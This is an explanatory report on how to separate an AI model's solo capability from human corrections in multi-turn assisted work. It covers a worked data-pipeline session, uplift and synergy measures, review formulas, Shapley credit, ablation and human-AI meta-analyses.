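# Separating model capability from human correction in multi-turn assisted work

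## What does it mean to separate a model's capability from a person's correction?

In much work with AI models, a person asks for something, the model writes a draft or changes some files, and the two go back and forth until the work is good enough or someone gives up. Often the model is an agent, meaning it can run programs, edit files and look things up by itself between human messages. A good result shows what the person and the model could do together, but not what the model could have done alone, because the person may have set the task, caught mistakes and steered the model away from approaches that wouldn't work. Researchers in human-AI teaming, software engineering and AI safety all face this problem, but they use different terms for it.

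### One session and eight human turns

Suppose an analyst at a retail company is working with a coding agent on the data pipeline that loads each night's sales into a revenue report. The analyst first says that revenue for the German shops has been double what it should be since Monday, and asks the agent to find and fix the fault. Real sessions often begin this way. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, draws on logs from a commercial coding assistant, and about 53% of the 13,530 sessions that changed code opened with a clear symptom but no suggested cause.

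The agent finds that every sale arrives twice, through two feeds, and it keeps the older feed. In the second turn the analyst mentions that the shops changed their till system on Monday and that the older feed will soon stop. No file in the repository mentions the change. The agent switches to the newer feed, adds a rule that keeps only the latest row for each order number, and reports success. In the third turn the analyst looks at the new report and replies only that Tuesday's total is now too low. The agent runs the job again and wrongly attributes the gap to late data. In the fourth turn the analyst explains that a refund carries the order number of the original sale, so the rule discards the sale and keeps the refund. The rule also needs to check the transaction type, which is in a column the agent had already read.

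The agent offers two working versions, a three-line change and a rewrite of the whole loading script, and the analyst chooses the three-line change (turn five). Reloading Monday's sales requires raw files from a backup drive, which the analyst plugs in (turn six). The analyst then asks for a nightly check to catch future duplicates (turn seven). When the agent proposes tidying the rest of the script, the analyst compares the totals with the bank deposits, finds that they match, and ends the session (turn eight).

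The eight turns contain seven kinds of human input.

| Kind of input | Turn | Correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the goal | 1 and 7 | No |
| Supplying private context | 2 | No, because the agent could not have known |
| Noticing an error | 3 | Yes |
| Explaining or making the repair | 4 | Yes |
| Choosing among outputs | 5 | No, because both versions worked |
| Acting in the physical world | 6 | No |
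| Deciding when to stop | 8 | No |

A correction is a human turn that identifies or repairs an error in the model's work. Steering sets or changes the goal, the plan or the next step without pointing to an error, as the request for a nightly check does. An intervention is any human turn after the first instruction, so the term includes both. By these definitions, the analyst intervened seven times but corrected the agent only twice, so a count of messages would overstate how often the agent needed correction.

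A correction can be hard to tell apart from a choice. If the long rewrite had been faulty, choosing the short version would have amounted to noticing an error. One message can also serve several purposes, so *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions with new agents, allows several tags per message. It counts a message as corrective if the person says the agent's work is wrong, incomplete or off track, and gives a smaller weight to a nudge that only implies doubt. It does not count new requests, neutral checks, approvals or background information.

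### Why missing context says little about the model

The message about the till system looks like a correction, since the analyst objects to what the agent did. It would probably count as one in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions. Its "correction" label covers messages in which the user provides missing information or redirects the approach. The paper's example is a user pointing out that the agent overlooked an available field in a programming interface, which the agent could have found. The label does not distinguish that case from the till system. *SWE-chat* reports that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This rate measures friction well but model error poorly, because some of the pushback may have supplied facts that the agent never had, and users presumably let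 other errors pass.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, provide a theoretical basis for the distinction. A person can improve on a model either by having information the model lacks (information asymmetry) or by handling the same information better (capability asymmetry). To study information asymmetry, they trained a model to predict house prices from a table of data, then showed people its prediction with a photograph of the house. Someone who raises the estimate after seeing the photograph has not shown that the model uses its table badly.

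In principle, an evaluator can tell the two apart by giving the model the missing fact and running it again. If the analyst had mentioned the new till system at the start and the agent had still kept the wrong feed, the mistake would have been the agent's own. The refund error was the agent's own, because the agent had the decisive column from the start.

However, an agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, and failing to ask is also a weakness. In the example, the agent saw two feeds and had no good reason to prefer either. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. A failure caused by missing context is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can do a job once it has the facts, but better evidence about whether it can tell that it lacks them.

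People also cannot always supply everything in advance. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out that they often discover what they want only by seeing what they do not want. Some benchmarks reproduce this with a simulated user, a language model that plays the human and holds details back at first. In one travel-planning task, the hidden details included a budget of $6,300 and a taste for Mexican and Indian food. A first itinerary that costs $7,000 would not be evidence of poor planning, because the model had not yet been told the budget.

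### Three scores and three comparisons

Separating the model's contribution from the person's takes three measurements on the same tasks. Human-alone performance is how well the person does without the AI system, usually with ordinary internet access. Model-alone performance is how well the system does with no human input after someone has set the task. Joint performance is how well the two do together.

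Suppose analysts working alone repair 20% of a set of broken pipelines, the agent alone repairs 50%, and analysts with the agent repair 60%. Uplift, which some papers call augmentation, is joint performance minus human performance alone. Here it is 40 percentage points, and it measures how much access to the agent helps the analysts. The gain over the model alone is joint performance minus model performance alone. It is 10 points, and it measures how much performance would drop without the analysts. Synergy is joint performance minus the better of the two solo scores, so it shows whether working together beats giving the whole job to whichever party does better alone. It is also 10 points here, because the agent has the better solo score.

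In this invented example, synergy equals the gain over the model alone because the model scores higher alone than the human does. Synergy is the joint score minus the higher solo score, so it is always the smaller of the two differences. If the human scored higher alone, synergy would equal uplift instead.

| Case | Human alone | Model alone | Joint | Uplift | Gain over the model alone | Synergy |
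|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stronger | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Human stronger | 50% | 20% | 60% | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Human spoils the model's work | 20% | 50% | 45% | 25 | −5 | −5 |

In the bottom row, an experiment that only compared people with and without the agent would show an uplift of 25 points, but it would not show that the agent did better alone.

Most experiments do not measure how well the AI performs alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents conduct and update, gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can be used only to estimate uplift. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, requires all three baselines wherever the outcome permits, but notes that some outcomes, such as how much a human learns, have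 no meaningful AI-alone score. Physical work raises a similar difficulty. An agent cannot plug in a backup drive, so a model-alone score for the full job requires either a robot or a helper who does only what the model asks.

Papers define "synergy" and "uplift" differently, so readers need to check definitions before comparing numbers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines synergy as a joint result more accurate than either the human or the AI alone, which agrees with the subtraction above. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses the word for the average boost a model gives to joint performance, which is closer to uplift. It reports a boost of 16 percentage points for the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 24 for GPT-4o. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies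 "uplift" to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

### The model alone is not a fixed quantity

Even with no human to vary from one run to the next, the model's solo score depends on the tools the tester provides, the number of attempts, the time allowed and the wording of the prompt. Adjusting these to bring out what a model can do is usually called elicitation. Suppose the agent that scored 50% had one attempt and could not run the pipeline, while the analysts' agent could test its changes and try again all afternoon. Some of the 10-point gain then comes from the extra attempts, but subtracting one score from the other attributes all of it to the analysts.

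The effect can be large. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly and use far more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) than benchmarks normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 points on average, though they used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. On two software benchmarks whose budgets were already generous, more tokens added little more than a point at most. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark, by 6 to 17 points over the first answer. A gain of that size could account for most or all of the analysts' 10 points.

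Feedback also mattered on some benchmarks. In one condition the models learned only that the system had saved their answer, and in the other they learned whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmission added about 9 points without this verdict and 25 with it. On three of the five benchmarks, the verdict made no significant difference to success. The analyst gave roughly this kind of feedback by saying that Tuesday's total was too low. Pointing out an error can therefore help a great deal even without an explanation, and an automatic test can sometimes detect the error instead of a person.

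A baseline can also be too generous. On most of their benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved if any submission was correct, so a model gets credit without having to choose the right submission or stop at the right time. When they scored only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was steepest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. A person who chooses an output or decides when to stop is contributing to the result, but those decisions don't have to come from a person.

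A tester also cannot get the baseline from the transcript of a joint session. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, explain that resending a user's old messages to a new agent fails because each message responds to what the recorded agent did. A complaint about a premature code commit, for example, makes no sense to an agent that has not committed anything. Sending only the opening message withholds the private context and then penalizes the model for lacking it. For the data pipeline, a fair solo run would start with the news about the tills, give the agent the tools it had in the joint session, and allow it a comparable amount of work. That run would still measure capability at only one computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of the budget, and a person's measured contribution will then vary with it too.

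### Why the separation matters

Forecasting automation requires knowing how well the model scores alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model with two thresholds, one where an AI is good enough to help a person and one where it is good enough to replace them. The person and the AI can do better together than either does alone only if the AI reaches the helping threshold first. A joint score of 60% does not show whether the AI has passed the replacement threshold, because it might score 10% or 60% alone. Forecasts will predict automation too soon if they mistake joint success for autonomy, and too late if they rely on a weak baseline. They also have to count everything the person does around the model as part of the job. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted mathematics and machine learning, leaves the researcher to steer,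 verify results, confirm their originality and decide which ones merit publication, even at its highest level of autonomy.

A related difficulty is how to divide credit between the model and the person. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper written with the help of an AI system, mentions an estimate that about 80% of the useful content came from the system, but does not treat it as a measurement. Instead, it gives a table of what the system proposed, what the mathematician repaired and what the mathematician supplied independently. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, take the same view of such percentages in general, because time spent, length of text, number of proof steps and originality would each give a different split.

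This separation matters most when the task is harmful. Some safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that many of these thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI help. Who that human is matters just as much. If a model gets nine steps of a dangerous procedure right and one wrong, a test of the model alone may record a failure, but how much danger the model adds depends on whether the user can find the wrong step.

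## How can the credit for a joint success be divided?

The simplest way for a person and a model to share a result is a single round of review. The model gives an answer, and a person either accepts it or sends it back. Five probabilities describe what happens. The model is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the person catches the error with probability d, and the repair works with probability r. If it is right, the person rejects it anyway with probability f, and the rejection spoils it with probability h. The chance that the final answer is right is then

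joint success = p(1 − fh) + (1 − p)dr

Here fh is the share of right answers that the review spoils, and dr is the share of wrong answers that it repairs.

### When review helps and when it hurts

A hypothetical reviewer catches half of all errors (d = 0.5) and repairs 60% of those (r = 0.6), but also rejects one right answer in ten (f = 0.1) and spoils half of those (h = 0.5). If the model is right 70% of the time, the reviewer repairs 9 of the 30 wrong answers in every 100 and spoils 3.5 of the 70 right ones, so success rises from 0.70 to 0.755. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same, equally skilled reviewer repairs 1.5 of the 5 wrong answers and spoils 4.75 of the 95 right ones, so success falls from 0.95 to about 0.918.

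Repairs and damage balance when p = dr/(dr + fh), which is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857. Above that point, the model does better without this reviewer. As models improve, it becomes more important that reviewers leave correct work alone. Even a reviewer who caught every error but still spoiled 5% of the right answers would lower the 95% model's score to about 0.93. The formula uses fixed rates for the reviewer. If a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to catch, the break-even point will be lower.

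In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) measured all of these rates for reviewers that were language models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same solutions without access to the answers, and Gemini revised each solution that a reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Caught errors repaired | Right answers rejected | Rejected right answers spoiled | Final score |
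|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 9 of 41 | 18 of 52 | 3 of 18 | 58 |
| A mid-sized model from another developer | 27 of 48 | 12 of 27 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 1 | 64 |
| A much weaker model | 2 of 48 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 52 | none rejected | 52 |

The model caught the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but its gain of six points could be due to chance. It rejected 18 right answers but changed only three of them, all to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, the final score would have been 43. So r and h depend on how the model responds to a review as well as on the review itself. If a person's corrections keep failing, the person may be giving bad advice, or the model may be ignoring good advice.

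*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, somewhat supports the idea that review hurts most where the first answer is probably right. When five models reviewed their own answers, they made 342 worse and 233 better. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to spoil.

Repeating the same review does not remove the problem. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divided self-correction into the chance of keeping a right answer (1 − fh in the notation above) and the chance of fixing a wrong one (dr). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if both stay constant, accuracy converges to dr/(dr + fh), which is the break-even point. With the rates above, a model that starts at 0.70 goes to 0.755, 0.791 and 0.814, while one that starts at 0.95 goes to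 0.918, 0.896 and 0.883. Both approach 0.857, so after enough rounds the quality of the first answer makes no difference. The predicted curves closely matched five rounds of self-correction by eight models. In those experiments the model saw only its latest answer each time. A person remembers earlier rounds and may get better or more tired, so their rates are less likely to stay constant.

Review also takes time, and some errors matter more than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to check an answer. Suppose an answer is right with probability q, an error costs L, a check costs c, and a checked answer still has a probability e of being wrong. Checking then lowers the expected cost if q is below 1 − e − c/L. If e is 5% and a check costs a twentieth as much as an error, checking is worthwhile only for answers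 that are less than 90% likely to be right. In the example with the 70% model, review adds 5.5 points, so it is worthwhile only if a check costs less than 5.5% of the loss from an error.

### Counterfactual harm

A joint score shows only the net effect of repairs and damage. A reviewer who repaired 5.5 answers in 100 and spoiled none would also lift the 70% model to 75.5%, but would be safer to rely on. Researchers call this damage counterfactual harm, meaning that the answer would have been right without the help. They usually study it with the roles reversed, when a person starts out right and a model's advice leads them to a wrong answer.

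*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures using sets of candidate answers. Harm is the probability that the AI's set leaves out the correct answer, given that the person's set contained it. Complementarity is the probability that the AI's set includes the correct answer, given that the person's set missed it. These measures correspond to the two halves of the review formula, with the person answering first and the AI reviewing.

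In their experiment, 50 people saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of one type it contained, giving a range of three whole numbers. They then saw a set of numbers suggested by an AI, looked at the image again for half a second and revised their guess. With one version of the AI, people whose first range included the right number dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's set also included it and in 35.3% when the AI's set left it out. With another version, people whose first range missed the right number added it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 6.4% when it did not.

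Some of that difference may not be due to the advice, because images that misled the AI may also have been harder for people. Noorani and colleagues provide more convincing evidence because they randomly assigned participants to assistants with strict or loose limits on harm. Participants whose assistant had the loose limit gave up right answers more often.

In a longer conversation, it is less clear when a person "had" the right answer. It could mean that their latest guess included it, that their last two guesses did, or that they proposed it at least once. Noorani and colleagues let the user choose the rule, so two evaluators could report different rates of harm for the same conversations. It may also be impossible to minimise harm and maximise accuracy together. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) found a trade-off between the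 two in data from two human-subject studies.

### The same model over twenty steps

Small differences in accuracy at each step make a large difference to the chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes the task with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. Now suppose a person repairs 60% of the model's errors and never makes a correct step wrong. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98, and the pair finishes 67% of the time. Crediting the 67% to the model would imply that it makes two errors in 100 steps, when it makes five.

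Review that spoils some correct work does much more harm over a long task. The reviewer from the first example, who turns 0.95 into 0.918, would cut the completion rate from 36% to about 18%.

The value of a person's skill also depends on the model. In every row below, the person repairs 60% of errors and does no damage.

| Model right at each step | Model finishes alone | Pair finishes | Gain over the model alone |
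|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 19% | 18 points |
| 95% | 36% | 67% | 31 points |
| 99% | 82% | 92% | 10 points |

With the weakest model, so many errors get past the person that most attempts still fail, while the strongest model leaves little to repair. Real errors are not independent. One hard step may cause most failures, and a single correction could then produce nearly the whole gain.

### Why there is no unique split

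Suppose the person in the 95% row could not do the task at all without the model. Removing the person loses 31 points, and removing the model loses 67. The losses total 98 points, but only 67 are available to divide. Both subtractions count the repairs in full, because each repair needs a person to spot the error and a model to do the rest of the work.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a standard way in game theory to share such a total. It adds the contributors one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in value, and averages each contributor's credit over every possible order. Suppose the human alone scores 0.2, the model alone scores 0.5, and together they score 0.8.

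| Order of arrival | Human's credit | Model's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human, then model | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model, then human | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With n contributors, contributor i receives the sum, over every group S that excludes i, of

[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [value of S with i − value of S]

where |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two contributors it is always one half.

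The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions, set out in *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026). The shares must add up to the total (efficiency), anyone who adds nothing gets nothing (nullity), contributors who add the same amounts get the same share (symmetry), and the credit for two results together is the sum of the credits for each (additivity). Meeting these conditions makes the Shapley value a principled convention, but it doesn't make 0.25 a measurement of anything the human did.

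With two contributors, the split depends only on the joint score and the gap between the solo scores. Very different pairs can therefore receive identical credit:

| Human alone | Model alone | Joint | Human's credit | Model's credit | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
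| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.375 | −0.05 |

In the first three rows the human gets a credit of 0.25, whether the model alone would have scored 30%, 50% or 70%. In the last row the human makes the result worse but still gets positive credit, because the average includes the order in which the human arrives first. The gain over the model alone is much more useful than the credit for someone who wants to know what would happen without the human.

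Shapley credit also ignores other ways of reaching the same result. Doron-Arad and Mossel extend the theory to cases where the creator of a work could have taken several routes, and prove that under the four conditions, credit depends only on what each contributor added to the route actually used. If the analyst with the broken sales pipeline explained the refund error, the analyst gets the credit for the explanation, even if an automatic test would have found the error a minute later. But the automatic test is what matters for evaluating capability. An evaluator can account for it by measuring the model's solo score with the test available, but that changes the values used in the calculation.

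The same theorem implies that a researcher can get more credit for worse work. Suppose a researcher can publish either their own clumsy proof, worth 0.1, or a model's much better proof, worth 1, to which they would add nothing. Shapley credit gives the researcher 0.1 for the clumsy proof and zero for the better one, so a researcher who wants credit will choose the clumsy one. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that dropping both additivity and a weaker version of it removes this conflict. One rule that then works gives an equal share to everyone who could have contributed by any route, which they compare to a list of citations. This rule rewards the better proof but gives almost no information about how much each person contributed.

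Another approach is to trace ideas through the conversation instead of calculating shares of credit. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper, describes a framework that breaks a shared goal into requirements and follows how earlier turns influenced each one. In that work, the AI had limited influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions, some of which users did not recognise as the AI's. A trace shows where an idea entered the conversation, but not whether the other party would have had the same idea a turn later.

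### Estimating a person's ability to work with a model

The examples so far don't distinguish between people, who differ both in what they know and in how well they use a model. Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann try to separate the two in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. Their main data come from ChatBench, a public dataset of answers from people, models and person-model pairs to the same multiple-choice questions. It covers 667 people and 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the basic design, each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people averaged 55.5%, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

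The analysis uses item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. For person i and question j:

log-odds of a right answer alone = θᵢ − βⱼ

log-odds of a right answer with the model = κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so zero means 50%, one means 73% and two means 88%. The person's ability is θ when working alone and κ when working with the model. The question's difficulty is β, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when a model is available. To compare the two AI systems, Riedl and Weidmann split κ into one part for the person and one for the model, which turns the second line into κᵢ + κₘ − (βⱼ + γⱼ), where m is the model. This divides the credit in a sense, since each joint answer now has one term for the person and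 one for the AI.

The two terms add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. A one-unit boost raises a person's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 73% on a hard question, but only from 90% to 96% on an easy one. Riedl and Weidmann also looked for interactions in log-odds. They found no sign that some people benefit especially on hard questions, but skill at working with a model helped more on questions the model tended to get right. Adding the two terms is therefore only an approximation even in log-odds, and the split is more complicated when the gain is counted in extra correct answers.

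Riedl and Weidmann use "AI synergy" for what this report calls uplift, a boost of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Adding these boosts to the human average gives joint scores of roughly 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama. The joint score beats the better of the two partners by about 9 points for GPT-4o, which was already ahead of the average person, and by 16 for Llama, which was behind. GPT-4o therefore has the larger uplift but the smaller synergy. Both models date from 2024. Current models would answer many more of these questions alone, so a human partner would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

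People's ability working alone and their ability working with a model were related but distinct. The correlation was 0.34, equivalent to solo skill explaining about 12% of the variation in how well people do with AI. That may be too low, because three questions are a very noisy test of ability and noise can weaken a measured correlation. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which is probably closer to the truth but still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

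Part of the difference may come from how people write their messages. Riedl and Weidmann used a language model to score each person's messages for signs that they were thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher scores got better responses from the AI, while people who were better at answering the questions alone did not. If the way people write does affect the responses, then users are partly responsible even for the text the model writes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the same model, GPT-4.1, rated both the messages and the responses in the main analysis, and the researchers did not assign people to write in different ways.

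To test whether people improved simply by copying the AI's answers, Riedl and Weidmann looked at the questions the model could not solve alone, meaning those it got right no more than half the time. People still improved by 0.80 in log-odds on these questions, compared with 1.40 on the ones the model could solve. For someone with an even chance of answering correctly alone, that means rising to about 69% rather than 80%. This weakens the copying explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that is right on 40% of attempts will often give people a correct answer to copy.

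A further check covered 1,395 cases in which a person first answered alone and only one of the two answers, theirs or the AI's, was right. If people chose without regard to who was right, the rate at which they kept their own right answers and the rate at which they adopted the AI's right answers would sum to 1. The actual sum was 1.47, so people could tell, at least some of the time, whose answer to trust. That ability is a contribution even if they never improved on the AI's reasoning.

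The results looked quite different when the AI gave advice but could not hold a conversation. In an older dataset, 1,621 people judged book and beer reviews or answered logic questions, either alone or after seeing an AI's answer, its confidence and, in some conditions, an explanation.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Joint | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
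| Book reviews | 84% | 88% | 91% | +6 points | −11 points |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 82% | 89% | +11 points | −13 points |
| Logic questions | 65% | 58% | 69% | +25 points | −14 points |

The human-AI pair did better than either partner alone on all three tasks, but on all 23 items the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The gains came from following the AI when it was right. Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast between the two datasets as evidence that back-and-forth conversation adds something. They may well be right, but the datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The advice on those 23 items was also always wrong, whereas a chatbot that fails a question on most attempts is sometimes right.

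Conversation did not remove the harm either. Simulations from the fitted model suggest that people working with GPT-4o switched from wrong to right on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. With Llama, the figures were 25% and 12.3%. GPT-4o's advice was correct in about two thirds of its users' switches from right to wrong, so a more accurate model would not have prevented those switches.

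### Removing a correction and running the session again

Statistical models of this kind estimate average contributions across many people. To find out what one message contributed to one session, an evaluator can remove it and see what happens, which is called ablation. In the pipeline session, the analyst's fourth message explained that refunds share an order number with the original sale. An evaluator could restore the files and conversation to just before that message, then let the agent continue several times under different conditions.

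| What the agent gets instead of the explanation | What the original message's advantage measures |
|---|---|
| No message, and the agent carries on alone | The whole message, minus any recovery the agent would have made anyway |
| "Try again" | The explanation, beyond the news that something is wrong |
| As many attempts as the joint session used, with an automatic test | What the person adds beyond retries and a test |

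The comparison has to include a rerun without the correction, because agents behave differently each time and sometimes recover unaided. Canale and Soulis (2026) use such a comparison in *ReplayRCA* to score models that diagnose other agents' failures. They restore the exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with the proposed correction, and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also replay the agent's original action and let it continue five times. The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the placebo. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the correction and one of five after the placebo, the correction scores 60 points, not 80. Earlier work they cite found that unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures, but the rate will vary with the agent and the task.

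Comparing the reviewer's help with a bare "try again" separates the credit for noticing an error from the credit for explaining it. In the first example, the reviewer caught 15 errors in 100 answers, and the model fixed 9 of them with the reviewer's help. Suppose it would have fixed 6 after a bare "try again". Noticing the errors then accounts for 6 repairs, and explaining them accounts for the other 3. This split is less arbitrary than most, because a reviewer has to notice an error before explaining it.

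For some models the explanation may add very little. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models several attempts at puzzles with different levels of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini scored best when the experimenters only saved their progress and prompted them again. GPT-5-Thinking scored best with suggestive feedback, although under one style of prompt its score fell as the feedback became more informative. Training also changes how much an explanation adds. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models using only phrases such as "Let's try again" after wrong answers, and accuracy over several turns rose by up to 14%. After such training, the same human explanation adds less.

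However, "try again" carries information if it is sent only after errors, because it reveals that the answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues found that this verdict alone can help a lot. A stricter placebo would also send the message after some right answers, so that it carried no information.

Equal retries raise a similar issue. If a model is right 70% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts will be right in 91% of cases. That is higher than the 75.5% it reached with the human reviewer, but the extra attempt only helps if a test or a reviewer can identify the right answer. Choosing between the two at random still gives 70%. This kind of selection may be a large part of what a person adds in a long session.

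This is easiest when the correction is the last human message, because removing an earlier one affects everything after it. Suppose the evaluator deletes the analyst's third message, which said that Tuesday's total was too low, and replays the rest. The fourth message still explains the refund problem, so the agent fixes it, and the third appears to have contributed nothing. If the evaluator also deletes the fourth message, the agent may never produce the two versions that the analyst chose between in the fifth. The final message ends the session because the totals match the bank deposits, but in the new run they may not match, and a real analyst would have kept going. Replay can therefore understate a correction's contribution when a later message repeats its content, or overstate it when later messages no longer fit and no one adapts them.

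One could try every combination of messages and compute each message's Shapley value. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses Shapley values this way to divide credit among single utterances in social dialogues. The analyst's eight messages give 256 combinations, each needing several runs, and most of these combinations would be conversations that no person would have had.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used replay to test how a single model reply affects the outcome of a conversation. In conversations where a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece, they replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", then replayed the remaining user messages unchanged while the model wrote new responses. Among 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64% contained at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Replay works fairly well here because a message that reveals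 another piece of the task makes sense whatever the model has just said, which isn't true of most corrections. Even so, Li and colleagues state that their effects hold only for the recorded messages and don't account for how users would have adapted.

Their results also show that a single rerun is weak evidence. In 40 of the conversations, they compared each edited replay with an unedited one, and the edit still raised the average score by about 8 points out of 100. But when they repeated 60 of the strongest interventions under settings meant to minimise randomness, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

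A more modest design measures only the assistant's next reply, so it doesn't require simulating later messages. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people who played a game with an AI coach, rewrote single human messages while keeping the assistant, the earlier conversation and the state of the board the same. It then compared the assistant's next replies and found that the effects held across four assistant models. The researchers chose this method over simulating whole participants because their simulated conversations differed from human ones. The method isolates a message's effect on the next reply fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the person and the model would have eventually succeeded, since that depends on what the person would have said afterward.

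## Do people working with a model do better than the model alone?

Published evidence suggests that people working with a model usually don't do better than the model alone. People with an AI system tend to do better than people without one, but in experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the pair did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. These findings come from two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments) by the same three researchers, one from 2024 and one from October 2026. However, few experiments with current kinds of AI tested the AI by itself, and the results vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

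### Reading the effect sizes

Both meta-analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual scores. Suppose 20 people take a test without AI and average 60 points, while 20 others take it with AI and average 66. If the standard deviation in each group is 12 points, the difference is half a standard deviation. Small samples slightly exaggerate this ratio, so Hedges' g shrinks it:

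g = [1 − 3/(4N − 9)] × (difference in averages)/(standard deviation)

Here N is the total number of people, 40, so g is 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 69% of the people without it.

Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It has no units, so researchers can use it to pool results on accuracy, speed and essay grades. However, a pooled g does not translate into percentage points, because its size also depends on how spread out the scores are. A six-point difference gives a g of about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 12 points, but about 0.25 if it is 24.

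### The older experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Humans working with AI did better than humans alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (an effect size of 0.23). These figures are now mostly of historical interest because, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, most of the experiments predate frontier language models, and many used simple classifiers.

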